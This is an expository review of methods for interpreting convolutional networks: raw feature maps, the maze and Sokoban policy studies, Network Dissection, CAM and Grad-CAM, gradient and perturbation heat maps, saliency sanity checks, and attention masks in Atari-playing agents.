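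Szymanski and colleagues assume that codes in hidden layers are generally distributed. They argue that dropout, a training method that switches off random units at every step, would be unlikely to work if each feature depended on its own unit. They treat every unit as a mixture of patterns that the whole layer shares, and this mixture can differ a lot from the layer's overall activity. In their example, one pattern has a strength of 10 in the layer and another has a strength of 1. A unit that weights the first by 0.01 and the second by 1.5 receives 0.1 from the first and 1.5 from the second, so the pattern that dominates the layer is a minor part of that unit.

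### Maps that people have read correctly

Drawing raw maps is still useful because not every channel is such a mixture. Yosinski and colleagues were surprised to find separate channels for text, flowers, fruit and faces in the fourth and fifth layers of a network trained on photographs. Bau (2017) likewise notes in *Network Dissection* that individual units sometimes come to represent concepts people can interpret. For example, networks trained to recognise places develop units that detect objects.

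*Kinematic analysis of structural mechanics based on convolutional neural network* (2024) shows four first-layer maps from a network given a diagram of a structure, and concludes from them that one channel should be a hinge detector and another a bar detector. That may be right, but a channel that detects small round shapes could produce the same map as a hinge detector. Yosinski's team tested their face channel more widely, on live video and photographs, and it kept responding to faces when the size, pose, lighting and surroundings changed.

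Changing the input shows what a channel responds to, but not whether the rest of the network uses the channel. Yosinski's team point out that their network has only one path from input to output, so everything it uses must pass through every layer. A drawing of a whole layer therefore includes everything the later layers could use, but they may ignore some of it. To find out which activations they use, we have to change the activations themselves and see whether the output changes. Two groups have done this with game-playing networks.

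### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 15 convolutional layers that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In other mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner instead. One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells. The researchers looked through the activation maps and picked out 11 channels whose positive activations followed the cheese when they moved it.

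The researchers then ran the network on a second maze, recorded the values of these 11 channels and put them into a run on the first maze. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's position, this swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. The researchers measured the effect at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Over 200 mazes, the most likely move there changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the network uses the channels to locate the cheese, but they also have some other influence.

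The researchers ran a more direct test by writing a false cheese position into a map. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer alone. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze, though less reliably when the target was far from the usual route to the top-right corner. The researchers then removed the cheese and computed the average probability per step of taking the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving real cheese to the target worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found. The code for the cheese is therefore distributed, although some of the channels involved are readable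 on their own.

Across all free squares in 30 mazes, swapping the 11 channels changed move probabilities by an average of 1.26% with cheese in random places and 0.88% with cheese in the same place. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Mini and colleagues concede that this effect is weaker than they would expect if their account were entirely accurate. A few important squares could have changed much more than the average, and the 40% figure for the decision squares suggests that they did.

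A channel's label can be wrong outside the conditions in which people assigned it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels have a clear meaning such as "go up" or "go right". Following these channels leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right region, but they often point to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. Someone who had seen only mazes like those in training could easily have labelled these channels "the way to the cheese".

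### Plans in a box-pushing game

The strongest case for raw maps comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays it well. The network has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and it runs them three times before every move, carrying their values over from one run to the next. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many of them, which they call path channels, store the network's plans. Each of the simpler path channels represents one direction, and a high activation at a square means that a box (or the player) will move in that direction from there.

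In one test, the researchers erased the channels' memory by setting the value that a channel had carried over to zero and letting the network recompute it from the screen and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested random sets of 37 path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

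Another test was to edit the maps to make the network choose a different move. They compared this with editing through probes, which are small models that earlier researchers had trained to read the plan from many channels at once. The scores are the share of attempts that succeeded, over 10,000 moves:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next move for the whole board | 99.7% |
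| Channels that hold the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the player | 53.2% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe for player moves | 20.7% |

The player's path channels scored lower because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was. The raw channels did better than the probes for both kinds of move. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A more elaborate method of reading a network is therefore not always better than looking at its channels.

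These maps are also a counterexample to the second premise. The network uses smooth functions such as tanh in place of ReLU, so almost none of the values in the maps are exactly zero, and not all the values off the path are close to zero. The network places negative values at obstacles, and its filters spread them back along a path that leads into an obstacle. This erases the path and lets another replace it. A drawing that cut off everything below zero would be cleaner, but it would no longer show how the network discards a path that leads into an obstacle.

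The bright squares mark where a box will be pushed, sometimes more than ten moves later. A bright square may therefore be empty floor on the current screen, so it would be a mistake to read it as what the network attends to. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one channel can already represent the second push while another represents the first.

Both games have features that make channels easier to interpret. The board is a grid, and in the Sokoban network every square has its own cell in every map. The receptive fields are large enough to cover most of the board, but the network has learned in training to store information about each square in that square's cell. There are also only a few kinds of object, and a researcher can move one without changing anything else. Photographs lack these features. Even in Sokoban, 29 of the 96 channels combine several directions,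 and the researchers could not find a meaning for 21 others.

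## Heat maps computed from a trained network

The Sokoban researchers could inspect all 96 channels of their network by hand, but VGG16 produces 4,224 feature maps for a single photograph. A heat map replaces these maps with one picture. Some methods keep only the strongest activations, some add up the maps, and others trace an activation or a class score back to the pixels. Nearly all of these methods work on any trained convolutional network without changing it, but each discards information.

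### Keeping only the strongest activations

In Network Dissection, the source of the strict overlays described earlier, Bau gives each channel *k* its own threshold *T<sub>k</sub>*, which only 0.5% of its activations *a<sub>k</sub>* over all images exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

This threshold adapts to the channel's scale, so it keeps as many cells from a channel with weak activations as from a strong one. It also keeps the same share of cells in dense and sparse channels. For a 14 by 14 map, that share is about one cell per image on average.

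The method then compares the surviving cells with labelled regions to find out what the channel responds to. The images come from a collection called Broden, whose labels cover 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. The method measures how well the marked region *M<sub>k</sub>* of the enlarged map matches the region *L<sub>c</sub>* labelled with concept *c* by dividing their overlap by the area they cover together, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU), with both areas added up over all images:

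$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Bau counts a channel as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, which requires little overlap. If both regions cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, because 8/192 is about 0.042. However, high scores are often impossible because the activation threshold keeps only 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when every kept pixel lies inside the concept's region.

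For each channel of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, human raters looked at the image regions that most activated it and decided whether its label fitted most of them. Among channels that people had found interpretable, the raters accepted 37% of the labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. For labels written by people, they accepted 82% and 91%.

The main result is that the channels training produces are easier to interpret than arbitrary combinations of them. Bau replaced the 256 channels of this network's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The mixtures came from a rotation that preserves all the information, so a next layer that undid it would give exactly the same outputs. The threshold keeps 0.5% of the entries in either case, so the drop can't simply come from the mixtures having more bright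 cells. A later paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reaches the same conclusion. These results support drawing channels one at a time, although many channels still match no concept or respond to several.

### What the weaker activations contain

Later researchers have examined the 99.5% of a channel's activations that the threshold discards. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) split the non-zero activations of each channel in the last layer of ResNet-18 into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched the active positions. In 93% of the 128 channels examined, the weakest range matched only vague combinations such as "black or blue or grey", which the search also returns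 for untrained networks. This happened in 37% of channels for the second-weakest range and almost never for the top three.

There is a case for ignoring the faintest activations, but Network Dissection's threshold removes far more than those. La Rosa and colleagues found that the concepts often became more specific from one activation range to the next, and that weaker activations tended to cover the surroundings of the object marked by the strongest ones. They also judged by hand whether each channel's concepts were related, though they warn that these judgements are subjective. Over the full range, about 85% of channels responded to unrelated things, compared with 31% in an earlier study of the strongest activations alone. A thresholded map can therefore make a polysemantic channel seem to have one meaning.

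Matching a concept doesn't prove that the network uses the activation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tested this by masking activations, and found that masking weaker ranges changed the predictions about as much as masking the strongest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much accuracy and error changed on each ImageNet image. They then sorted the images by the channel's average activation and added up the changes, starting with the most strongly activating images:

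| Share of images, strongest first | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 10% of images account for about 30% of the effect, rather than the 10% expected if every image mattered equally. Strong activations therefore matter more, especially in deep layers, but more than two thirds of the effect comes from the other 90% of images. Oikarinen and Weng sorted whole images, so their figures don't measure how much of the effect is lost by cutting off weak positions within one map.

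Labels based on the strongest activations can also mislead. One ResNet-50 channel activates strongly for snow and skiing and less strongly for dog-like animals. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, give an example from the output of a small convolutional network. Squares appeared on the left of its training images more often than elsewhere, so the network could use position as a shortcut. The six images with the highest "square" score were all large squares. Among six random images with a score near zero, three showed other shapes on the left. Six images is a very small sample, but the example shows how images with middling scores can reveal a shortcut that is not apparent in the highest-scoring ones.

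### Adding up the channels

Another option is to keep all the activations and add up the maps. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (2016) sums the absolute values of all channels at each position, or their *p*-th powers:

$$F(i,j) = \sum_k |a_k(i,j)|^p$$

With *p* = 1 this is a plain sum, while a larger *p* emphasises the strongest activations. The result no longer shows which channel was active, and it leaves out the weights the network applies next. For example, adding up the first-layer edge filters that Yosinski and colleagues measured would mostly show the coarse ones.

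Class activation mapping (CAM) weights each channel by its effect on one class before adding. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, use networks in which the last feature maps go through only two more steps. The network adds up each map over all positions (or averages it, which differs only by a constant factor), and then multiplies the result by a weight *w<sub>k,c</sub>* for channel *k* and class *c*. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

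$$S_c = \sum_k w_{k,c} \sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j) = \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k(i,j)$$

The values of the heat map *M<sub>c</sub>* add up exactly to the class score, so each value is the contribution of its position to that score. This gives *M<sub>c</sub>* a clearer meaning than most other heat maps.

Take a dense channel and a sparse one, each with four positions. The table shows their plain sum, their sum of squares and the heat maps for two classes:

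| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense channel | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sparse channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain sum | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sum of squares | 16 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Class A (weights 0.1 and 1.0) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Class B (weights 0.5 and −1.5) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

The dense channel dominates the plain sum. In the map for class A, the non-zero entries that made the original map hard to read are still there, but they are faint because the network gives the dense channel little weight. Position 4 provides 2.4 of the total score of 3.4. For class B, the same activations give a map that is bright at the first three positions and negative at the fourth. Weighting therefore makes a dense map easier to read only when the network gives little weight to the dense channels. If the network uses evidence from everywhere in the image, an accurate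 heat map will be bright everywhere.

CAM requires a special network design. To use it on AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers, add a new convolutional layer and train the networks further. This usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, but AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two more layers to recover most of the lost accuracy.

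"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest region above 20% of the maximum and comparing it with a hand-drawn box around the object. The networks were trained without such boxes. With five guesses allowed per image, GoogLeNet with CAM had an error rate of 42.9%, or 37.1% with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes. An AlexNet trained on boxes had an error rate of 34.2%, and a GoogLeNet trained on boxes had 26.7%. These results show that the maps are good at finding objects. They are weaker evidence that the maps show what the network uses, because a map that correctly revealed a reliance on the background would score worse.

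### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special design. In place of a single weight from channel to class, which most networks don't have, Grad-CAM uses derivatives. It averages the derivative of the score *y<sub>c</sub>* with respect to each activation over all *Z* positions of the channel, and uses the average as the channel's weight:

$$\alpha_{k,c} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_k(i,j)}, \qquad L_c(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_{k,c}\,a_k(i,j)\right)$$

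In a network with the design that CAM requires, every position of a channel has the same derivative, so averaging the derivatives loses no information. The map is then the same as CAM's apart from a constant factor and the ReLU. In other networks, the derivatives can differ between positions. Suppose a channel's activations raise the score in the left half of the map, with a derivative of 1, and lower it in the right half, with a derivative of −1. The average is 0, so the channel contributes nothing to the heat map even though the network uses it at every position.

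The final ReLU sets negative values to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only what supports the class. They found that without it the maps sometimes also highlighted other things and located objects less accurately. For class B in the table above, the ReLU would change the fourth position from −1 to 0, so it would look as if it had no effect, although it counts against the class.

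With VGG16, Grad-CAM gave the wrong box or class for 56.5% of ImageNet photographs with one guess, compared with 57.2% for CAM. With five guesses, CAM was slightly better, with an error of 45.1% compared with 46.4% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was therefore about as good at locating objects, and it did not change the network's accuracy, whereas the changes needed for CAM raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

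Both methods produce a map with only as many cells as the layer they use, such as 14 by 14 for VGG16. A map this coarse can show that a cat's body matters but not whether the network relies on its stripes. To add finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged heat map by a pixel-level map from another method, guided backpropagation, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

Channels can also be combined without weighting them by class. Matrix factorisation, for example, groups channels that tend to be active together into a few patterns.

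### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Pixel-level methods work backwards through the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, start from a single activation and reconstruct the part of the image that caused it. They call the tool a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It works in five steps:

1. Run the image through the network, and note which position held the largest value each time a pooling layer chose one.
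2. Choose an activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at the position noted in step 1.
4. Apply ReLU, then run the layer's own filters over the result, flipped vertically and horizontally.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer below until the result is a picture.

The reconstruction resembles a small piece of the original image. It can show what a channel responds to when the photographs that activate it look unrelated. In one example from Zeiler and Fergus, the photographs have little in common, but the reconstructions show that the channel responded to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also used reconstructions to find flaws in AlexNet. Those from the second layer contained artefacts caused by the first layer's large stride. Reducing that layer's stride from 4 to 2 and its filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 removed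 the artefacts and improved accuracy.

A deconvnet solves the problem of density because step 2 removes all but one activation. It shows where that activation came from, but not how it affects the output. Zeiler and Fergus measured the effect separately, by sliding a grey square over the image and recording how much the probability of the correct class fell. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the classifier depended on the dog. Both examples were hand-picked, but they are direct evidence that the strongest map can respond to a different part of the image from the one the classifier relies on most.

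### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

An input gradient starts from the class score instead of an activation. It is the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel, and the heat map shows how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel. The gradient includes all paths through the network, so the viewer doesn't have to choose a layer or channel.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes two known faults of this approach. One is saturation. Suppose a score rises with the strength *x* of some feature until *x* reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the derivative is 0, so the feature looks unimportant, although removing it would reduce the score from 1 to 0. The integrated gradients method deals with this by averaging the derivative over all values between an empty input and the real one, then multiplying the average by the difference between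 the two inputs. Here the derivative is 1 over the first half of the range and 0 over the rest, so the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the feature's full contribution.

The other fault is noise. The derivative can jump up and down between nearly identical images, which gives speckled maps. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the image *n* times, computing a map *E* for each noisy copy, and averaging them:

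$$E_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} E(x + g_m), \qquad g_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the standard deviation σ of the noise is usually 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. The same averaging works with any gradient method. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the average describes a neighbourhood of similar images, so it is less specific to the image in question. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that the noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. Such values don't occur in the network's normal inputs, and by the paper's own measure they add up to 12.6% new noise to the map.

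Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps by setting every negative derivative to zero at each ReLU on the way back from the score to the pixels. This removes all evidence against the class or unit in question at every layer. The method became popular because its maps are sharp and easy to recognise, but sharpness alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Removing patches and watching the output

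Prediction difference analysis measures the effect of an image region by removing it, as the grey square does. However, a grey square is itself an unusual sight, and the network may react to it. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, therefore replace each patch with plausible alternatives. They draw ten random versions of a 10 by 10 patch from a statistical model that takes the surrounding pixels into account, run the network on each, and average the resulting probabilities of the class. The relevance of the patch is the change in the logarithm of the odds:

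$$\text{WE} = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2 \frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the class for the full image and *p*′ is the average probability without the patch. If removing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the relevance is about 3.2. A negative relevance means the patch was evidence against the class. Each pixel's relevance is the average relevance of all the patches that contain it.

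The resulting maps also show evidence against a class, which Grad-CAM hides. For a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the correct answer, while parts of its body counted against it, probably because they looked like a white wolf, the network's second choice. The maps also depend on whether they explain a class's score or its final probability, which the network computes by comparing the scores of all the classes. For an image of an elephant, the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps of their scores looked alike, but the maps of their probabilities differed and showed that the network used the ears to distinguish between them.

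Zintgraf and colleagues also applied the method to hidden layers to show which pixels raise or lower the activations in a feature map. In GoogLeNet, one map in the middle of the network responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background.

Accuracy of this kind is slow. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 46,000 positions for a 10 by 10 patch, and with ten versions of each the network has to process some 460,000 images. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 minutes per image for AlexNet and 70 for VGG. Grad-CAM needs one pass forwards and part of a pass backwards. (Researchers have also made perturbation heat maps for programs that play Atari games, with a cheaper way of hiding parts of the screen.)

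Removing one patch at a time also underrates evidence that occurs twice. If the network can recognise a cat from either ear, hiding one ear changes little, so both look irrelevant. The sampling has a similar effect because it replaces a patch that is predictable from its surroundings with almost the same pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an advantage because such patches are redundant, and their maps do concentrate more closely on the object, but the network may still use those pixels.

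### The randomisation test

By 2018 there were many ways to make heat maps, and researchers often chose between them by how convincing the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed that this can be badly misleading. They compared several kinds of heat map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

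The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. A heat map that depends on the learned weights should then change. The paper applies this test to Inception v3, an ImageNet network, in 17 stages from the output layer down to the input. It also tests smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A second test trains a network on shuffled labels. The network then has to memorise arbitrary answers, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

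| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | passes |
| Grad-CAM | passes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | mixed: signs change, but the outline of the object remains |
| Guided backpropagation | fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fails |

The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was random. Such a map can't help find a fault in a network, since it would look the same if the fault were fixed. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation and deconvnets partly just recover the input image.

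The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. A handwritten digit has a background of zeros, so the product is zero there whatever the network does, and the digit's shape always appears. For a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after several stages. The similarity to the original map disappeared almost at once when Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed value, but much of it remained when they ignored the sign. A heat map that shows only the size of each value therefore hides a change that the viewer needs to see.

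Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues saw its maps change as they randomised the network's weights. But on SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between images, its Inception v3 maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may make any two of them score as similar.

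Even an untrained network produces edges in a heat map, because of the pattern of zeros after ReLU. A single 3 by 3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions, is enough to show this. The derivative of that sum with respect to a pixel is the total of the filter weights whose outputs at the neighbouring positions are above zero. In an even patch of sky, the nine outputs are usually all above zero or all zero, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. At an edge, some outputs are above zero and others are zero, so the value changes, whether or not the filter has been trained.

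Passing the test is only weak evidence in a method's favour. A program that turned the network's weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because new weights would produce different speckle. The test can rule out a method for some purposes, but it can't show that the highlighted regions are the ones the network uses.

Researchers also dispute what a failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. If an image contains one object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both highlight the object, since there is nothing else to highlight. In the paper's experiments, each image contains two objects, such as a digit and another shape, and one network is trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good heat map should highlight only the object that determines the answer. The input gradient and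 guided backpropagation both did this, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't explain why the method's maps of ImageNet photographs hardly changed when the weights did. Anyone who wants to use the method would have to repeat the test on their own network and images.

### Evaluations in 2026

Grad-CAM is still in use ten years later, and some applied papers now test its maps as well as printing them. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) did so for a network that recognises hand signs. The deletion test blurs the pixels step by step, starting with those that the heat map rates highest, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under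 the resulting curve, averaged over 200 images:

| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Grad-CAM clearly beats a random order, and the paper's randomisation test showed that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the learned weights. But a random order is easy to beat because the hand takes up a compact part of the image. Any map that covered the hand would probably do well, whichever fingers the network relies on. The maps are too coarse to show which fingers those are, because each cell in their 14 by 14 grid covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

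*AgroVisNet* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a later variant, Grad-CAM++, in a network that detects diseases on the leaves of radish, potato and pointed gourd. When only the highlighted region was visible, the network's confidence fell by an average of 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM did better, and it again passed the randomisation test. Still, a drop of 41.5% suggests that the highlighted region leaves out much of what the network used, unless the network was reacting to the unnatural look of a partly hidden leaf.

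Tests like these measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the drop in the prediction after removing the top-rated features from the drop after removing everything else. A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a map marks only one of the cat's ears, that ear is enough to identify the cat, but removing it barely changes the prediction.

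*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, sets a stricter standard, under which a map should mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. According to the paper, test results change with the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the test follows the predicted or the correct class. The paper also cites a benchmark in which Hooker and colleagues removed the top-rated pixels and retrained the network. Several heat-map methods did little better on that benchmark than a random ranking.

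## Attention layers built into the network

Heat maps like those in the last section are estimates, made after training, of what a network used. An attention layer's mask is instead part of the calculation, because the network multiplies its feature maps by the mask before it reaches a decision. Anyone can read the mask while the network runs. Much of the research on such masks uses programs that play Atari video games, where researchers can soon tell from the score whether the added layer does harm.

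### From feature maps to mask to output

A simple version comes from Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*. Their program begins with the three convolutional layers of the standard Atari network, which turn the last four screens into 64 feature maps of 7 by 7. The rest of the calculation has five steps:

1. At each of the 49 positions, the network rescales the 64 activations so that their squares add up to 1.
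2. Two layers of 1 by 1 filters turn these 64 numbers into a single score *e*(*i*, *j*).
3. A fixed function turns the scores into weights *m*(*i*, *j*), which form the mask.
4. The network multiplies all 64 activations at a position by that position's weight.
5. The remaining layers use the result to estimate how many points each possible move will bring in the long run, and the program picks the best move.

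The rescaling in step 1 makes the mask easier to interpret. Without it, a position with very large activations could dominate the result despite a small weight.

Designers differ mainly in the function they use in step 3. Common choices are

$$\text{softmax: } m(i,j) = \frac{e^{e(i,j)}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{e(i',j')}}, \qquad \text{sigmoid: } m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-e}}, \qquad \text{SoftPlus: } m = \ln(1+e^{e})$$

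Softmax is normalised, which means that the weights of a mask always add up to 1. Sigmoid and SoftPlus compute each weight from its own score alone. To see the difference, take a mask with four positions and suppose that a second important object appears at position 2, which raises the score there from 0 to 3:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
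| Softmax | 0.907 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| Sigmoid | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| SoftPlus | 3.049 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.049 |
| Scores after | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Softmax | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| Sigmoid | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| SoftPlus | 3.049 | 3.049 | 0.693 | 0.049 |

With softmax, the weight at position 1 falls by almost half although nothing has changed there. A softmax mask must also assign weight somewhere, even when nothing on the screen matters. *TaskSense* (2026) rejects softmax for the first reason, because relevant information can be in several places at once and those places should not have to compete for weight.

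Independent weights have the opposite weakness, because the network can set them all high and let everything through. *TaskSense* therefore penalises the expected total weight during training. This penalty would have no effect on a softmax mask, whose total is always 1. SoftPlus weights also have no upper limit, and their absolute size means little because, as with activations, the next layer's weights can cancel any change of scale.

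Apart from rounding, none of these functions gives exactly zero, so by the strict count we applied to feature maps, all these masks are 100% dense. They are easier to read than feature maps because there are only a few per image and most of their weights can be tiny.

### Two masks for a racing game

Yang and colleagues tested their program on eight games, using sigmoid masks in three and softmax masks in five. For their case studies, they gave the attention layer two masks and looked at the strongest position in each. In the racing game Enduro, one mask usually peaked at the player's car and the other at cars further ahead. When the program had 13 cars left to overtake, the second mask's peak moved to the counter at the bottom of the screen. Once the program reached the target, both peaks settled on the flags that mark success, and it stopped driving. Shortly before the next race, the second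 peak moved to the mountains and sky, whose colours mark the dawn, and the program started to accelerate. In smog, the second peak drifted to the empty fields beside the road, and the program sometimes hit other cars.

This is a plausible story of how the program plays, but the architecture supports less of it than the pictures suggest. The network adds the two masked copies of the feature maps together before the next layer:

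$$m_1(i,j)\,a_c(i,j) + m_2(i,j)\,a_c(i,j) = \big(m_1(i,j)+m_2(i,j)\big)\,a_c(i,j)$$

The layers that choose the move therefore receive only the sum of the masks, which does not show which mask a weight came from. The program's behaviour also did not always follow the peaks. Yang and colleagues saw no collisions while the second mask peaked at the counter, so the shift had no visible effect on the driving.

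Yang and colleagues first drew the masks by stretching each 7 by 7 grid over the screen, but the bright squares did not line up with the objects because each cell depends on a much larger area than its square. They then took the highest score in each map, computed its derivative with respect to every pixel, and blacked out the pixels where the derivative was small. The published pictures are therefore also input gradients, but of an attention score instead of a class score. They show which pixels affect the weight of the strongest cell, but the information that passes through that cell can come from other pixels in its receptive field.

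With the attention layer, the program scored higher in seven games and the same in Pong, compared with the researchers' own run without the layer. The largest gain was in Space Invaders, from 3,001 to 19,670 points, or 555%. However, the published score for the program without the layer is 18,789, which reduces the gain to 5%. In Seaquest, the gain is large compared with either the researchers' score or the published one.

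### Queries for "what" and "where"

In Yang's network, the weight at a position depends on the current feature maps. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019), the weight also depends on what the program saw earlier. The convolutional part of this network outputs 128 channels of 27 by 20 cells. The network uses 8 of these channels, called keys, to decide where the weight goes, and the other 120, called values, to carry information onwards. It adds 64 fixed channels to both groups to encode each cell's position on the screen.

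A separate network with a memory of earlier screens outputs four queries, each a list of 72 numbers that matches the 8 keys and 64 position channels. For each query *q*, the attention layer computes a score for every cell, a softmax mask and an answer:

$$e(i,j) = \sum_l q_l\,K_l(i,j), \qquad m = \text{softmax}(e), \qquad \text{answer}_c = \sum_{i,j} m(i,j)\,V_c(i,j)$$

Here *K* and *V* are the keys and values with the position channels added. A cell gets a high weight when its numbers in *K* match the query. Summing over positions then reduces the 540 cells to one list of 184 numbers. The program chooses its move from the four answers, the queries, its previous move and its last reward.

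A query that is zero in all 64 position entries selects cells by their content, such as a ghost anywhere in the maze, and the position channels of the answer give the location. A query that is zero in the 8 content entries selects a fixed place, and the answer describes what is there. Trained queries mix the two, and Mott and colleagues coloured each mask to show whether content or position contributed more. In Enduro, one query's mask moved along the horizon and then followed oncoming cars, mostly by content. Another query's mask covered the road just ahead of the player, mostly by position.

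Attention masks can be bright in places that are usually empty. In Space Invaders, two masks had bright spots on either side of the player's ship, and when a bullet crossed one of them, the ship moved the other way. Mott and colleagues call these spots "trip wires". Even when a spot is empty, the absence of a bullet is useful information.

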